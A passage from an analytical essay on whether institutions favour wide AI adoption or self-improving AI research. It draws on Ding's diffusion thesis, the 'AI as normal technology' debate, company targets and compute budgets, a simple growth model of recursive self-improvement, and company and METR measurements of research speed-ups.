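- Ball favours agreements between government and industry, according to a critical review, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. It reports that he would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The reviewer fears that this would create a monopoly with government support.

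Shared standards address the pressure to delegate most directly, because a company loses less by being careful if its competitors have to be careful too. Without something like Apollo's reports, a government could hardly tell whether a limit was working, though the reports themselves would not restrain anyone.

Ball also thinks that people who consider a handover to AI inevitable have overestimated its speed. He argues that someone who had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today would probably have predicted much higher unemployment and a much greater loss of human control. He concedes that he could be wrong, and that society might have to give up many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous companies began to outcompete those run by humans. Employment is an imperfect measure of human control, since a company could let AI make its most important decisions while keeping most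 of its staff.

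## The view that wide use of AI matters more, and what institutions put first

The fourth view of the competition puts wide use of AI first. Ball's point that AI has changed society less than its abilities would have suggested is central to it. If this view is right, an institution that put self-improvement ahead of everything else would be making a mistake. There is some historical evidence on whether it is right, and the targets and budgets of companies and governments show how many of them agree with it.

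### Germany's dyes and America's machine tools

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most developed case for this view. The Wire China, which interviewed him about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarizes the book as arguing that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race. Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer. In *Engines of Power* (2021), he and Allan Dafoe write that these technologies stand out because they spread almost everywhere, keep improving and work well in combination with others.

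Ding thinks that several countries usually get hold of a new general-purpose technology at about the same time, and that the one that adapts it to the most industries pulls ahead, often decades later. This differs from the common theory that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits before its rivals can compete. Adapting a technology that widely takes large numbers of competent engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors, so a country needs what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and technical standards that produce those engineers.

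One of Ding's historical cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. The United States overtook Britain, then the leading industrial economy, in output per person. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which cut metal so accurately that one part could replace another without hand-fitting. Germany had also looked like a strong candidate to replace Britain. It was ahead of the United States in science, its universities led the world in chemistry, and before the First World War its companies made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes.

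American gunmakers were among the first to use these tools on a large scale. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars then adopted them, and an improvement made for one industry often helped the next, whereas a better dye mostly helped people who coloured cloth. The United States also trained many practical mechanical engineers, and its manufacturers agreed on standards for things like screw threads, so machines from one workshop could be used with parts from another. British inventors had pioneered machine tools, but British industry was slower to adopt the American methods.

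The comparison cannot show that diffusion alone made the difference, because the United States also had a huge home market, a growing population and plenty of coal and iron. A lead in one narrow field can also matter a great deal in war if an enemy attacks where that lead helps. Germany's lead in chemistry mattered in this way when the British blockade cut off imports of Chilean nitrate, and German factories made the nitrates for explosives from nitrogen in the air instead.

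Ding and Dafoe also expect a general-purpose technology to change military power across many functions, over a long period, and partly through the civilian economy. Electricity, for example, gave navies better equipment and made factories more productive, so countries could build more ships. They criticise much of the writing on military AI for treating AI as a narrow invention like the aircraft carrier.

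With two imaginary countries, the argument looks like this:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Time that AI saves on tasks where people use it | 30% | 20% |
| Share of all work where people use it | 10% | 40% |
| Time saved across the economy | 3% | 8% |

Country A has much better AI, but country B gets more than twice the benefit. To catch up by improving its model, A would need AI that saved 80% of the time on every task. It could also catch up with its present model by raising the share of work that uses AI from 10% to about 27%, which seems much easier. For a cyberattack, though, the bottom row hardly matters, because B's wider use of AI in work such as accounting doesn't help if its defences can't stop A's best system.

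### Why adoption takes so long

Electricity spread slowly even after people knew it worked. The economist Paul David (1990) reports that in 1899, two decades after the invention of the carbon-filament lamp, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took about twenty more years to reach 50%.

Part of the delay in factories came from their layout. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and workers and managers had to learn a new way of running the factory.

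In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare AI to the electrification of factories. They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers first create a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Early adopters learn to use the product, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a faster first stage does little to speed up the other three.

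The limits are strictest where mistakes can do serious harm. An AI system can learn chess in a few hours by playing millions of games against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their developers needed more than two decades because they could not let early versions crash millions of times on public roads. Collective decisions are even less predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

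They also argue that most claims of rapid adoption confuse deployment, which makes AI available to people, with diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but seems to have had only about 200 million a year later. Most doctors told the American Medical Association they used AI, but that included having it type up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

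Even heavy use of AI can produce little of value. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while the real bottleneck remains because of regulation or some other outside constraint. In law, competition can cancel the gain, because if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer and better briefs, neither improves its chances and the judge has more to read.

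They claim that AI could not remove these limits by improving its own design, because most of them lie outside the AI. They therefore do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, though they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. This is consistent with their focus on what happens after a model exists, but it leaves adoption as the main test. Daniel Kokotajlo, an opponent of their view, provides one piece of evidence for it. In 2021, he predicted the technical development of AI remarkably well, but he has accepted that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong.

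### AI that does the work of adoption

By most counts of users, AI has spread faster than electricity or the internet. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and estimates that the internet took about five years to reach a similar level. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that about 80% of students at an elite American college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. It suggests that AI spread quickly because students already owned the devices they needed and could use the software without paying, whereas electricity needed power stations and wiring.

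Comparing these figures with David's is misleading. David measured the share of factory power that came from electric motors, while the AI surveys count anyone who uses AI, including someone who asks a chatbot one question a week. A closer comparison would use the share of work that people do with AI. Narayanan cites an estimate that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of US working hours in August 2024, although about 40% of adults used it. The same estimate puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours. Measured by share of hours, AI use in 2024 was roughly where the use of factory motors had been in 1899.

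People who expect fast change reply that the comparison with electricity will no longer hold as AI improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their reasoning. An electric motor cannot redesign the factory around itself, but sufficiently capable AI might learn on the job, adapt to an organisation's habits and solve the problems that slow its own adoption. A company would then adopt AI much as it takes on a new employee, without first rebuilding its procedures.

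This could reverse the result for the two countries. Suppose A's better AI does much of the work needed to introduce it, so the share of work that uses it grows by half each year, while B's grows by a tenth. After three years, A saves about 10.1% of its working time and B about 10.6%. A year later, A saves about 15.2% and B about 11.7%. Country A would overtake B through faster diffusion, which would result from its lead in building AI.

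*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises several more objections to Narayanan and Kapoor. It was published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. One objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor look too much at cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing a tool to predict sepsis while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own phones. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the 12% in the other survey who asked for a second opinion. Either at least one of the surveys is a poor guide to what doctors do, or doctors took the questions to mean very different things.

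The AI Futures Project also doubts that hours of use measure importance. A government official could change a country's trade by asking AI for a tariff formula in one short session. The group also sees no fundamental reason that AI should need decades to learn to drive, since teenagers learn in a few months. This is a fair reply if self-driving cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently, but a regulator may still want evidence of safety from many thousands of journeys, however quickly the car learned to drive.

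Productivity data do not yet settle the matter. The forecasting review notes that AI has had no visible effect on the economy as a whole, which could mean that integration is slow or that AI is at the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which companies pay to reorganise first and see the gain some years later. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, finds that larger firms, and those with more assets such as software and know-how, adopt earlier. These firms may also be better able to reorganise, so the gap between companies could widen even if all of them can buy the same model.

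The reply seems strongest where it concerns AI developers. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by governments, the military and AI developers themselves. Developers already have skilled users and face little regulation of how they do research, so the barriers that slow down a hospital hardly apply to them. AI research could become heavily automated while most of the economy was still rewriting its procedures. Developers would also have good reason to put their own AI first, while their customers would not.

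### What AI companies say they want

OpenAI has the clearest target. In October 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. It also announced plans for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first target "according to our measurements" and described the goal as a researcher that works under human supervision to make AI more capable and keep it aligned.

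OpenAI also promises a personal AI for every person on Earth, according to Daily Sabah, and sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. Narayanan and Kapoor see the use of engineers as a sign that AI companies are reluctantly accepting that they have to work to get AI adopted. Wide use and research support each other as long as customers pay for the research, but they conflict when both need the same chips.

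The other large developers have been less specific. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads but has not expressly said how close it is to full automation, the Los Angeles Times reports. It also puts more emphasis on the danger of losing control. Musk says each of xAI's models builds the next. Microsoft's Suleyman wants a "humanist superintelligence" that works within limits. Google has used its AlphaEvolve system to improve its chips, data centres and model training, but it can also use better AI in its search engine, phone operating system and cloud business. Judging by these statements, self-improvement is a priority at all five companies and clearly comes first at perhaps two or three.

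Statements of this kind may be partly meant for investors. Daily Sabah notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, around the time they were warning about self-improvement. A dated target is somewhat better evidence than a warning, because a company looks bad if it misses the target.

Some new companies exist only to build self-improving AI. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report from October, puts investment in these start-ups at more than $3 billion within six months and more than $5 billion since the start of the year. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Discovery Loop, co-founded by the former Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1 billion. Investors include Nvidia, which sells the chips these companies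 need.

Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence" and plans to automate AI research first and other sciences afterwards. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it then committed $410 million, 63% of what it had raised, to a single multi-year contract for computing power. Because the company has hardly any customers to serve, most of the computing power can only go to research.

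Another start-up, Mirendil, plans to sell self-improving AI research to everyone, according to Dina (2026) in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*. Two researchers founded it after barely a year at Anthropic. It raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and a quarter later it was discussing a valuation of $5 billion, Huxiu reports. These valuations rest on investors' hopes, since Huxiu also reports that no company in this field has yet made self-improvement work. If Mirendil succeeded, companies could buy a self-improving research system instead of building one, and the leaders would gain less from owning the best one.

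Chinese companies are making similar bets with less money. Chow reports that Luo Fuli of Xiaomi told an audience in March that developers had begun to see an "implementable and actionable path" to self-evolution. Huxiu lists work on self-evolution at Xiaomi, Alibaba, Zhipu, ByteDance and Tencent. It also describes a start-up that raised nearly 400 million yuan (roughly $60 million) within three months of its founding, a small fraction of what Recursive first raised.

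### Where the computing power goes

A developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between research and customers, so the split is better evidence of its priorities than a mission statement. The best public estimate of this split, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, is that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion, or 70%, went to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research compute went to experiments and other development work, and only a minority to the final training of models that OpenAI released.

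This supports the claim that self-improvement comes first, with two reservations. Research and development includes everything a company does to make better AI, whoever does it, so the figure shows that OpenAI put better models first, but not how much it cared about automating the research. The figure is also two years old, and OpenAI has many more customers now, so their share of the compute may well have grown.

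Spending on data centres is much larger but harder to interpret. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. That is about 145 times the total Huxiu counted for self-improvement start-ups since January. But a company can use the same data centre to train a model at night and answer customers' questions during the day, and three of the four companies rent computing power to others. The total shows how much demand for AI these companies expect, or how much they fear having too little of it, but not how the chips will be used.

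Adoption is growing more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, using the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is quick for a business technology, but companies that sell computing power are still building well ahead of use by ordinary firms. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of diffusion, some of their data centres will lack customers for a long time, and the owners will have a reason to use the spare capacity for research.

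### What governments pay for

American officials talk about AI as a race, but most of their published plans are about building and using AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It promises faster permits for data centres and power lines and supports exports of American AI to allies. It also identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations as the bottleneck, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, and proposes test areas where companies can try AI under lighter rules. The plan also supports research but sets no target for self-improving AI.

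The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closer to frontier research. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models on them and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department wants to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The mission automates research, but in fields such as energy and materials, so it is mainly an effort to spread AI through government laboratories. It could still help AI developers indirectly, for example through better chips or cheaper electricity.

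On 4 October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Despite the name, the job may involve supervising AI more than developing it, because days earlier Trump had promised to appoint someone to oversee a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. An appointment is also weak evidence of where a government will spend money.

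China's State Council set numerical targets for adoption in the "AI Plus" plan it issued in August 2025. The plan calls for more than 70% of the relevant users to have new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Officials who have to meet these targets may count people who barely use the technology, so a high figure would not prove that the economy had changed in the way Ding has in mind.

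China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes AI Plus and adds infrastructure. In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and other basic technologies, many of which China has had trouble buying abroad. Huxiu reports that a Shanghai state fund for future industries has also invested in several of the new start-ups working on self-improving AI, though their funding is tiny compared with that of a national programme.

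Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because computing skills are more widespread in its economy, although he admits that such forecasts are speculative. China's government has made diffusion a more explicit goal than the US government has. If Ding is right, it may have done so partly because China is behind in spreading AI.

Smaller countries can lead in adoption without building the best models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates and Singapore highest in the world, with more than half of working-age people using AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. The Emirates have also invested heavily in infrastructure. In 2025 they agreed with the United States to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is to use part of it. Emirati institutions do train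 their own models, but the country's main investment is in hosting and using AI that others have designed. The campus needs American chips, so high adoption won't protect the country if Washington stops the supply.

### Which institutions fit the claim

The claim that self-improvement becomes the first priority fits the start-ups best, because they work on nothing else. It also fits OpenAI well, since OpenAI has set a target date and used a large share of its compute for research. It probably fits xAI and Anthropic too, though neither has published a comparable breakdown of its compute use. These companies sell AI to customers who can easily switch to a better model. They can also adopt their own technology more easily than anyone else can.

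The claim fits Google and Microsoft only in part. Both want AI to speed up research, but they have large businesses that earn money whether or not AI ever becomes self-improving, and much of their capital spending will serve customers. The claim doesn't fit firms that only use AI at all. Most American firms had not adopted AI by the summer of 2026, and the McKinsey survey suggests that those that had would gain more from reorganising their work than from a slightly better model.

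Governments' published programmes don't fit it either. The American plans favour infrastructure and adoption, the Chinese plans favour adoption and independence in chips, and the Emirates fund infrastructure and use. Secret military programmes could be quite different. Public information suggests that the US military buys more AI than it builds. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to the AI Futures Project.

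A government that spends little on frontier research may still care about it a great deal. In the United States, private companies and their investors already fund the research, so the government can concentrate on permits, electricity and export rules. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that it can also intervene when it thinks a model matters for security. Such a government might put self-improvement first by taking control of a company's research instead of funding its own, and no budget would show this before it happened.

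## Whether AI that improves AI speeds up progress

Putting self-improvement first makes sense only if AI that helps with research speeds up progress and keeps doing so. Better AI adds to the research effort, but every improvement also uses up an idea that was fairly easy to find. Economists have a simple way to compare these two effects, and AI companies have begun to publish figures that help show which is stronger.

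### The condition for acceleration

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed number of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A common form of it is:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

- *R* is research effort, whether people or AI systems supply it.
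- *λ* (lambda) is the return to effort. If it is 1, twice the effort makes A grow twice as fast. If it is 0.5, twice the effort makes A grow only 41% faster, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- *β* (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same effort makes A grow 29% more slowly each time A doubles.
- *k* is a constant that sets the units.

While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to stop growth from slowing. Now suppose that AI does all of it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives:

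growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.6 makes each doubling about 7% shorter than the last, and a λ of 0.35 makes it about 11% longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go like this:

| λ (with β = 0.5) | λ/β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
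|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.1 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 18.2 months | 30.6 months | 16.7 years |

The cases are hard to tell apart at the start, even though they differ enormously by the end. The second doubling takes 11.2 months in the top row and 13.3 months in the bottom row, and measurements of AI progress are rarely precise enough to detect a two-month difference.

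If the top row continued forever, the doublings would become so short that A would reach infinity after about 15 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues point out that this kind of growth in nature usually meets a limit long before then and bends into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the limits are for AI research.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

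Measuring λ and β separately is difficult, but estimating their ratio is easier. When A has grown at a steady rate, the extra research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio λ/β then equals the number of times A doubled for each doubling of effort. A ratio above 1 means progress would accelerate once AI supplied the effort.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Progress would therefore speed up only if AI added to that effort, because a stock of good ideas does not speed it up by itself.

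Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the ratio to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought published in 2025. They argued that fully automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which software improves faster and faster without any additional chips. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, started with computer vision because it had the best data. Epoch AI had estimated that each doubling of research effort in that field came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency.

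They then raised the figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They also lowered it, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and the easiest ideas may be gone. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

A ratio of 1.2 corresponds to the top row of the table, while 0.4 would be well below the bottom row. The estimate therefore favours acceleration only slightly. It is also a large extrapolation from one set of data, from people working on image recognition to AI systems working on language models.

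### When experiments run short of computing power

Even a ratio well above 1 does not guarantee acceleration, because the calculation assumes that research effort keeps growing with A. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose a typical project takes ten days, five for designing the experiment and writing the code and five for running it. If AI does the design and coding 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over five days. Research is then roughly twice as fast, and even a far more intelligent AI could hardly speed it up further by designing and coding faster.

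If research effort stopped growing at that point, ideas would still get harder to find, so progress would slow even with λ/β above 1. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A would take 41% longer than the last, whatever the value of λ.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models, and most of the rest went to experiments. In September, OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

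The usual reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need. Most experiments involve training a model, and if A doubles, training a model of the same ability takes half as much compute. The same chips can then run twice as many of these experiments. More intelligent researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones, catch errors beforehand and end runs early when they are failing.

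How much AI research gains from more efficient software depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. Suppose a company can learn what it needs only from test runs that each use 1% of the compute used to train its largest model. Unless it gets more chips, more efficient software won't let it run more of these tests.

There is some evidence that scale matters in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times a year for the largest. They illustrate a possible consequence with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic efficiency and its training compute. If compute stays at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000,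 but raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

Nobody has settled how well research labour can replace compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. If the two are poor substitutes, as Demirer and colleagues found code and human review to be in their study of programmers, automation would give AI research one large boost, and further gains would then depend on building more data centres.

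### Following an improvement around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test the loop without knowing exactly how AI research works. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration", which is different from full automation, as one that continues even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing.

One analysis divides the feedback loop into three steps. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output changes when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and the acceleration sustains itself if that product is greater than 1.

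Two of the three numbers can be estimated from public data, at least roughly:

- **From effort to efficiency.** This is the ratio λ/β again. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff and the number of chips.
- **From efficiency to capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. A doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency has the same effect. In the units of their formula, the elasticity is about 6.5.

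This calculation still lacks a figure for how much a more capable model adds to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, one additional ECI point would have to increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. That increase would make algorithms 15% more efficient in the long run, which would raise the next model's score by about one point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also one point apart, so the test is whether Anthropic's research became 15% more productive when it adopted the newer model.

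To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies in early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is below 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

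At 9% per point, each point of progress leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and so on. In the long run, the loop still makes total progress about 2.3 times what other sources, such as hiring and new chips, would produce alone. Without those sources, progress would gradually stop.

The 9% estimate is weak, and there are good reasons to think it is too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely to be an overestimate, and labour is only one part of research effort. The fourfold figure also came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use a different model's score.

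But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point may have risen along the way. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the gain per point would have risen from 6% to 19%, and 19% is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think this gain has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold could also be lower. If λ/β were 1.8 instead of 1, a 9% gain would be about enough to reach it. Davidson and Houlden's range includes 1.8, although the two papers do not measure the ratio in quite the same way.

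### Temporary and narrow accelerations

An acceleration that met this condition could also be brief. AI is better at improving some parts of training than others, and some of the parts it is better at can only improve so much. If the code that runs calculations on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, even perfect code would only run twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" where AI can easily check its own work, as it can when it makes existing software run faster. A design for a new kind of model is harder to check, because the AI may have to train the model first.

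They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could improve quickly at mathematics and software while making little progress on work whose results take months to judge, such as running a hospital or planning a military campaign. This would weaken the claim that better AI improves everything an institution does. Narrow progress could still lead to broader capabilities, for example if a system found a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

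However, the calculation leaves out a financial feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the software loop. It already operates at the level of a single company, and it might sustain a software loop that is too weak to sustain itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

The best evidence on how much AI contributes to research comes from the companies that use it, and most of that evidence is self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* appeared in June 2026, and OpenAI published figures in September and November.

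| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code that each engineer adds per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic: speed-up in a small training task | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| Anthropic: Claude chooses a better next step than the researcher did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI: agents succeed without help on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
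| OpenAI: agents succeed without help on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

Every measure has risen, but the increases are much weaker evidence that AI progress is eight times as fast than they may appear. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. However, line counts measure only the quantity of code, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output with what they thought they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

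In the training task, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The comparison with people and earlier models is more informative, and shows a very large improvement at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score.

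Choosing what to do next is closer to the judgement that research needs. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude each session up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems useful as a second opinion when a researcher goes wrong, but much less able to replace the researcher.

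Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between poor supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

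Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at the coding work staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judges whether each session succeeded, so an error the models share could affect the whole series.

By OpenAI's count, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human labour in its research organisation by mid-August, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The agents' working time doesn't measure how much they contribute, since a night spent on a bad idea also adds to the total.

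OpenAI attributes its speed-up mainly to faster coding and troubleshooting. Teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw fewer visitors during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal, and OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from faster work and how much from added compute. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI completed successfully. Success without help on such tasks has risen a great deal since March, but the figures cover whatever researchers asked for, so a change in their requests could account for part of the rise. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to increase as fast as these measures.

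The companies chose what to measure and publish, and both benefit if customers and investors believe that progress on their AI is accelerating. But they have also disclosed weaknesses that make their figures less impressive, which is a reason to trust them more. The larger problem is that nearly all the figures measure steps in the research, so they could all rise while models improved no faster than before.

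### Tests by outsiders

Studies by outside researchers, reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues, have had mixed results. Si and colleagues' *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest caution about Anthropic's account that Claude already carries out a well-specified experiment about as well as a skilled person, because that skill may not be enough for a whole project.

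Estimates from outside Anthropic are also lower than the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers put their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Even that may be too high, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, according to METR research that Anthropic itself cites.

The most important test is whether models are improving faster. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached its warning threshold of two years' progress in one. It invited METR to check. According to Rodriguez, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, training data and interviews, and reported in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

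METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen. The line became about twice as steep around October 2025. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in the trend. Including the most recent internal models raised the estimated ratio of the new slope to the old from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

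The comparison also covers only work that is easy to score, or "well-specified tasks" in METR's wording, as quoted in Hyperdimensional. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to appear first in this kind of work, so the finding does not show that AI is improving twice as fast at everything.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

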